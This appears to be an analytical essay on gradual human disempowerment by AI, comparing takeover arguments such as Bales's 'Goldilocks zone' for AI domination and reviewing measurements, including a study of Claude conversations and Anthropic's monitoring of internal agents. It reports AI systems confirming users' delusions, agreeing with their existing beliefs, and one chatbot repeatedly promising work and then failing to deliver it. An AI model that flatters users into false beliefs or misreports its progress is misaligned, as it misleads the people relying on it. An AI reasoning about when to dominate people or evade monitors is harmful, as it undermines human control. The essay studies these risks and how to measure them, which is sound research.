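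Mitelut and colleagues want their formula to prevent a large gain in one goal from making up for the complete loss of another, but it doesn't do this reliably. Suppose the woman from the harvest crew could become a supervisor, a grower or a vet's trainee, and each goal is worth 5, for a total of 15. Her assistant then does something that raises the supervisor's job to 20 and makes the other two impossible. The formula multiplies the new value of every goal that has got worse by a penalty factor. If an impossible goal is worth zero, multiplying it by the penalty still gives zero, so her total rises to 20. Subtracting a fixed amount for each lost goal would come closer to what they intend.

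### Three kinds of loss in a takeover

Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, so his work is a useful comparison with arguments about gradual disempowerment. He first considers a quick argument that people must lose power whenever AI gains it, which assumes that one side's gain in power is always another's loss.

Bales rejects this because it confuses two kinds of power. Power *over* people is the kind involved in domination, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Power *to* do things is a capacity for a broad range of actions, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and the cured patients can do more too. The usual argument that AI will seek power is about power to do things, so its defenders still have to explain why people would lose anything if AI gained it.

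His three kinds of disempowerment only partly match the five losses:

| Bales's term | Closest of the five | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Domination** | Control over one's own actions | People may keep control while the dominant party chooses to oblige them, and Bales adds that the power must be illegitimate |
| **Incapacitation** | Agency, and influence over one's own life | It includes losing access to food, shelter and company, so a person with perfect judgement can still be incapacitated |
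| **Disenfranchisement** | The influence of humanity as a whole | A single human dictator would be enough to prevent it, so people can lose collective control without it |

None of the three is a loss of relevance or welfare. Incapacitation threatens welfare, but AI systems might look after people who could no longer build a good life for themselves.

Relevance has the opposite effect in Bales's argument from the one it has in Kulveit and colleagues'. Bales thinks AI systems would have reason to dominate people if human labour was useful to them or human resistance could threaten them. Systems much more capable than people might have little to gain from their work or fear from their resistance, and so have less reason to control them. Bales calls the range in between a "Goldilocks zone", where AI is strong enough to overpower people but still has some use for them or some reason to fear them.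 Becoming irrelevant might therefore protect people from domination. Irrelevance wouldn't protect them from a system that wanted their land or energy, and Bales notes that it would also remove one reason to avoid harming them.

Even inside this zone, force might not be the best strategy. An AI system might gain more by paying people for their work, just as countries often gain more from trade than from war. People might also have other AI systems on their side, which would make an attack riskier.

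Whether a takeover would go further depends largely on the AI systems' goals. A trading system whose goal is to give advice on one share within the next minute has little use for the world's resources, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, might never have enough. Bales finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, with highly capable systems pursuing this kind of unlimited goal. He considers the existing arguments for expecting such empowerment speculative and leaves the question open.

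Arguments about gradual disempowerment avoid some of these assumptions. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that any AI system seeks power. Bales himself mentions in a footnote that many systems with narrow goals might together disenfranchise people even if none of them aims to. But these arguments still require AI to become very capable. Kulveit and colleagues assume machines that can compete with people in almost every role, from work and government to companionship. Progress can be incremental and still have a very long way to go before machines can do this.

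Bales also describes a case in which people lose only relative influence. They keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which people have no say. By his definition, humanity is largely disenfranchised. He doesn't settle whether it is disempowered, partly because that may depend on whether the AI systems' civilisation is morally good. Someone who thinks morality demands that we put every available resource to good use has more reason to mind losing the galaxy than someone who wants people to live well on Earth.

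The table compares what each argument needs. The last two columns give the result of replacing its losses with a smaller one.

| Argument | Loss in the premises | Loss in the middle | Loss that makes the outcome bad | If people lose only relevance | If people lose only relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Relevance | Influence, then success | Control over humanity's future; welfare in the extreme version | Fails, unless votes and property stop working without it | Survives only as an argument about lost potential |
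| **Christiano** | Control, when measures replace goals | Influence, to patterns that expand | Success, and whatever the breakdowns destroy | Fails | Fails, unless the patterns come to dominate |
| **Critch and Russell** | Relevance, as workers and customers | Collective control over companies | Welfare and survival | Fails if laws still restrain the companies | Fails |
| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller losses, including autonomy and welfare | Resilience | Welfare, and the potential to thrive | Fails | Fails |
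| Mitelut and colleagues | Autonomy | Control | Welfare, largely by definition | Fails | Fails |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Influence | The means of restoring influence | Influence, if the loss is permanent and extensive | Fails | Fails, unless the smaller share curtails humanity's future |
| Bales | None at first; AI gains power | Control over one's own actions, or resources | Left open | Fails, and domination may become less likely | Holds for disenfranchisement only |

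## What do measurements made so far show, and which loss do they track?

Arguments about gradual disempowerment are mostly predictions. Few measurements exist of how AI has affected people's power so far, and most concern individual chatbot users, partly because chatbot companies have records of conversations. Nobody has a comparable record of what a town or country would have done if its people had wanted something else.

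### 1.5 million conversations

The largest study is by Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service for consumers. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models do the reading. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study:

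| | What could happen | A severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reality distortion** | The user comes away with false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | About 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| **Value judgement distortion** | The AI's values replace the user's own | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | About 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| **Action distortion** | The AI decides or acts for the user where values matter | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | About 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

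These are rates of disempowerment *potential*, because a transcript seldom shows what a user really values or does afterwards. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls prescriptions and shapes what patients believe about their health, so the potential for disempowerment is always present. Whether patients are actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor does what they would consider to be in their interest.

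They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 270), but none of actual value judgement distortion. The true numbers are probably higher, since few people who regret taking a chatbot's advice go back and tell it. Some users who had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative did go back, and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

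Even a severe rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 severe cases a day at 100 million conversations a day. But the rates are rough. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If one in ten of the "moderate" cases of reality distortion were really severe, the severe rate would rise by more than half.

Disempowerment potential varied widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (Anthropic's chart shows about 9.5%) and in about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations. The overall rate could therefore fall simply because more people were using Claude to write code.

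In most of the worrying conversations, users asked Claude for what it gave them, such as a judgment on whether they were in the wrong or the wording of a text message, and they seldom argued with the answer. Reality distortion came mostly from Claude agreeing with what users already believed, and only rarely from Claude making things up.

### Why the rate rose, and why users approved

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues instead looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

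The study could not identify the cause of the increase. Personal topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain it. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the sharpest rise, but the increase took several months, whereas a new model would probably cause a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The sample may also have changed. If better models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people send a thumbs down about bad code, and personal conversations make up more of the sample.

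Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They did so less often than average when they had apparently acted against their own values or judgement. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave a thumbs up more often than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

This matters for training, because developers use people's preferences to decide which answers to reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses for this on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. Ordinary training may therefore do little to either cause or fix the problem.

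### Why this is not quite a measure of agency

Sharma and colleagues measure what happens to a person on a particular occasion, whereas agency is a capacity. They therefore count deskilling or deference as disempowerment only if it leaves her with false beliefs, values that aren't her own or actions that don't fit her values. They also distinguish disempowerment from diminished agency, since someone can skilfully pursue a goal that an AI has pressured her into adopting.

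These distinctions make the study a better guide to autonomy than to agency. A resident of the town who asks her assistant about everything, and always gets accurate advice that suits her values, is not situationally disempowered, but she may still be losing the ability to manage without the assistant.

Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which don't amount to disempowerment but tend to accompany it. One of these, reliance and dependency, comes closer to agency. About 1 conversation in 2,500 was rated severe on this factor, with users saying, for example, that they couldn't get through the day without the AI. But researchers can't tell from one conversation whether the same person coped better a year earlier. To show a loss, they would have to follow people over time.

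### Testing the assistants

Assistants are easier to test than people. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues chose six kinds of assistant behaviour that they thought would support human agency. For each kind, an AI model followed their written instructions to generate 500 messages from imaginary users. They sent all 3,000 messages to 25 models, and another model marked each reply out of 10, taking off points for specific faults.

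| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **Asks clarifying questions** | Leaves out something the assistant needs to know | 24.2% |
| **Avoids manipulating values** | Cares about something odd, such as palindromes, more than about money | 42.1% |
| **Corrects misinformation** | Includes one false claim in a paragraph full of facts | 39.6% |
| **Defers important decisions** | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
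| **Encourages learning** | Asks for help in working out an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
| **Maintains social boundaries** | Asks the assistant to be, say, a boyfriend or a financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models weren't reliably better. The newest ones asked clarifying questions far more often than most older ones, but Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries and the later Claude 4 Sonnet only 12.7%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

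A low score can also reflect disagreement about what supports agency. When 468 people scored a sample of the replies, their agreement with one another was only 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model that did the scoring agreed better with their average, at 0.58, but that average is a weak standard because it combines conflicting opinions.

Suppose the woman from the harvest crew has decided, after thinking about it, that she doesn't much mind where she works, and has asked her assistant to choose. If it chooses the packing plant, it loses marks for not leaving an important decision to her. Sharma and colleagues would count this as potential disempowerment, but not as actual disempowerment if the job fits her values. On several theories of autonomy, the decision would be entirely hers.

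The benchmark therefore measures how assistants treat people in a single reply, which is one of many influences on agency. Sturgeon and colleagues make a similar point, and discourage treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise. They suggest randomised trials to test whether the six behaviours help. For example, one group of students could use an assistant that makes them work out the answers, and another group could use one that supplies the answers.

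### Fifty-one people who felt more capable

People who use AI every day often say that it has made them more capable. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. The participants kept video diaries, and the researchers interviewed them and watched them at home and at work.

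The most common experience was a stronger sense of being able to shape one's own life. Beacock and colleagues sorted these gains into five kinds:

- *instrumental*, such as fixing a door;
- *cognitive*, such as organising one's thoughts;
- *affective*, such as understanding one's own anger;
- *relational*, such as handling a difficult colleague;
- *structural*, such as dealing with the health system.

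Structural gains were less common than the others. Even people who felt more capable in their own lives rarely felt able to influence governments, the labour market or AI itself. A German actor described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. These responses are consistent with the idea that individual agency and collective control can move in opposite directions, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns people's feelings.

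The gains mattered more to participants than the mistakes. An American business owner asked her chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It said repeatedly that it would deliver, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she believed it had helped her go from fulfilling 60% of her potential to more than 80%. People with unstable lives and little support reported the largest gains. One of them used a chatbot as her nutritionist, adviser and "big sister". People who doubted their own judgement were more likely to defer to the chatbot and to blame themselves when it failed.

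Beacock and colleagues recruited only people who already used chatbots daily, so the study can't show how many people gain from using AI. Anyone who had tried a chatbot, felt worse and stopped would not have been eligible. Several of the researchers work for Google, which funded the study and sells a chatbot, although 40 of the 51 participants mainly used ChatGPT.

More importantly, the gains are perceived, and Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some may be illusory or may weaken people's abilities later. Some participants feared this too. One caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. The thumbs-up data are another reason for caution, because the users whom Claude had apparently misled were also pleased with it. Self-reports are useful evidence of how people feel, but they are least reliable when the AI has distorted what those people believe.

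### Indicators for relevance and control

For relevance and control, researchers have proposed more indicators than they have measured. Many of these indicators count how much people use AI, and *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that such counts don't distinguish empowering from disempowering use. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they might have lost something important, or they might just be getting more done. In the town, the farmhand who learned bookkeeping from her assistant and the one who stopped forming his own views would each count as one user.

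| Indicator | Latest figure | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Labour's share of income** | About 60% in the United States | Relevance, but only for small withdrawals of labour |
| **AI's share of output** | No general figure; one AI tool makes 4.5% of public code changes on GitHub | The spread of AI, and people's relative influence if output brings influence |
| **Share of decisions made by AI** | No general figure | Delegation, and at most people's relative influence |
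| **How often people override AI** | No general figure | Influence, and control if one also knows how often they should have intervened |
| **Who belongs to decisive coalitions** | No systematic count | Collective control under the formal rules |

Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios for 2030 from the figure for labour's share. That figure is the best established of the five indicators, but it is a poor guide to the cost of a general strike and does not measure strategic relevance.

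National statistics don't separate what AI produces from what people produce with it, so figures for AI's share of output come from narrow areas such as programming. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of the public changes on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. This figure counts every change equally, whether it corrects a comma or creates a new medical program. It also doesn't distinguish programmers who specified exactly what they wanted from those who accepted whatever the tool produced.

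Counting decisions is also hard because it is often unclear who made them. In *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, a LessWrong member describes trying to list a week's decisions, such as choosing a restaurant, choosing a supplier and wording an email. He could not tell which he had made and which he had only approved. This is weak evidence from one person, but anyone counting decisions for a whole country would need a rule for such cases. Anthropic (2026) avoids the problem in its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, by having Claude estimate how much autonomy users give it in each conversation. This measures delegation, and users who delegate work can still have full control if they can take it back.

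Override rates look more promising, since an override proves that people can sometimes change the outcome. But the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI was wrong. Suppose two councils each review 1,000 drafts a year and reject 10 of them:

| | Bad drafts | Bad drafts rejected | Override rate | Share of bad drafts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Council A** | 10 | 10 | 1% | 100% |
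| **Council B** | 100 | 10 | 1% | 10% |

The LessWrong post suggests telling them apart by sending reviewers examples they ought to flag and checking whether they do. If an auditor slipped 20 bad drafts into each pile, Council A would probably catch all of them and Council B about two. A commenter on the post warns that this would miss failures with institutional causes. A reviewer may spot the problem but keep quiet for fear of liability, or the organisation may take months to respond to her warning. The test therefore shows whether reviewers notice errors, but control also requires people to report and correct them.

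The post also suggests testing whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the picture they have in mind is in a stronger position than one who generates fifty pictures and keeps the best. Similarly, the council could forecast what the system would do in a drought before simulating one. If its forecasts were no better than guesses, it could hardly be steering the system. Good forecasts wouldn't prove that it was, because people can also predict things they don't control, such as the sunrise.

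RAND's model gives a reason to record who belongs to decisive coalitions, but nobody seems to have done so across real institutions. A count based on formal rules would probably show humans in charge nearly everywhere today. It would show the same for the town, where five humans hold all the votes and approve every draft.

### Claude "leads" 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This figure is an indicator of one kind of loss, but it could easily be mistaken for evidence of another, that people have lost control of a quarter of Anthropic's research.

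The announcement uses "leads" in a narrower sense. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

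This bears on the relevance of human work because a task at AL4 needs fewer hours from a person, though that doesn't always make each person easier to do without. The Next Web reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it. Suppose a piece of code once took an engineer three hours to write and one to check, and Claude now does all the writing. In an eight-hour day, an engineer used to finish two pieces and can now finish eight. Anthropic could produce as much code as before with a quarter of the engineers. But if it wants all the code it can get, an engineer who takes a day off now delays eight pieces instead of two. If Claude could do the checking too, her absence wouldn't delay any.

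The 26% therefore shows that people do less of the work, which is a reason to expect their relevance to fall, but it doesn't measure how much Anthropic would lose without them. To measure that, the company would have to see how its research went when the supervisors were away.

The figure shows even less about control. A professor whose students run every experiment can still control the research if she chooses the questions, can tell good results from bad ones and can stop a project. The figure would be 26% whether Anthropic's supervisors have that kind of control or approve whatever Claude produces.

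Anthropic has published monitoring figures that relate more closely to control. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked each action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Because the monitor is itself a program, this rate doesn't measure how often people overrode the agents. A separate system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automatic review, and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

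Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the system flagged one or two records in every 1,000. Together, these figures imply that people saw between one record in a million and one in two million through this route, though supervisors presumably saw many more in their work. So few escalations could mean that the agents rarely did anything wrong or that the monitors missed most of what they did wrong. Anthropic's published rates don't help to settle which explanation is right, but planting known faults would.

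The speed of the change is still a reason for concern about control. If AI leads more of the work each month, each supervisor has more to follow, and Anthropic says that AI's growing role in building AI could make the systems harder to understand or control. Any control also belongs to the company, so even perfect supervision by its staff would give the town's residents no say in what Anthropic builds.

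The 26% is also an uncertain measure of work. It comes from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk. The company plans to publish regular updates, but a month later EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still used the September figure.

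### What still has no good measure

Welfare is the easiest of the five to measure, because surveys of mood and life satisfaction are well established, though they can't be used to settle what a good life is. Labour's share of income is a usable but limited measure of economic relevance. Strategic relevance has no measure, because governments publish how many soldiers and officials they employ but not how many they could do without.

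Researchers have only partial measures of agency: ratings of conversations, tests of assistants and people's own reports. A better measure would come from comparing how the same people do the same tasks with and without AI over several years. Laboratory studies could do this for navigation or arithmetic, but it would be much harder for the ability to decide what one wants.

Influence and collective control have no good general measure. Formal power metrics exist, but researchers have mostly applied them to simulations and simple voting bodies. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a combined measure of different groups' power to shape AI, and note that researchers have paid little attention to measuring such power concretely. The Effective Altruism Forum post *I started with a workplace question* likewise says that indicators of how often AI shapes important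 decisions, and of how much influence people keep, still need to be developed.

Part of the difficulty is that evidence of control accumulates slowly. Only disagreements provide it, so if the town's council makes 40 decisions a year and agrees with the system on 95% of them, it gets two informative cases a year. It would need ten years to collect 20, unless it deliberately asked for things the system advised against.
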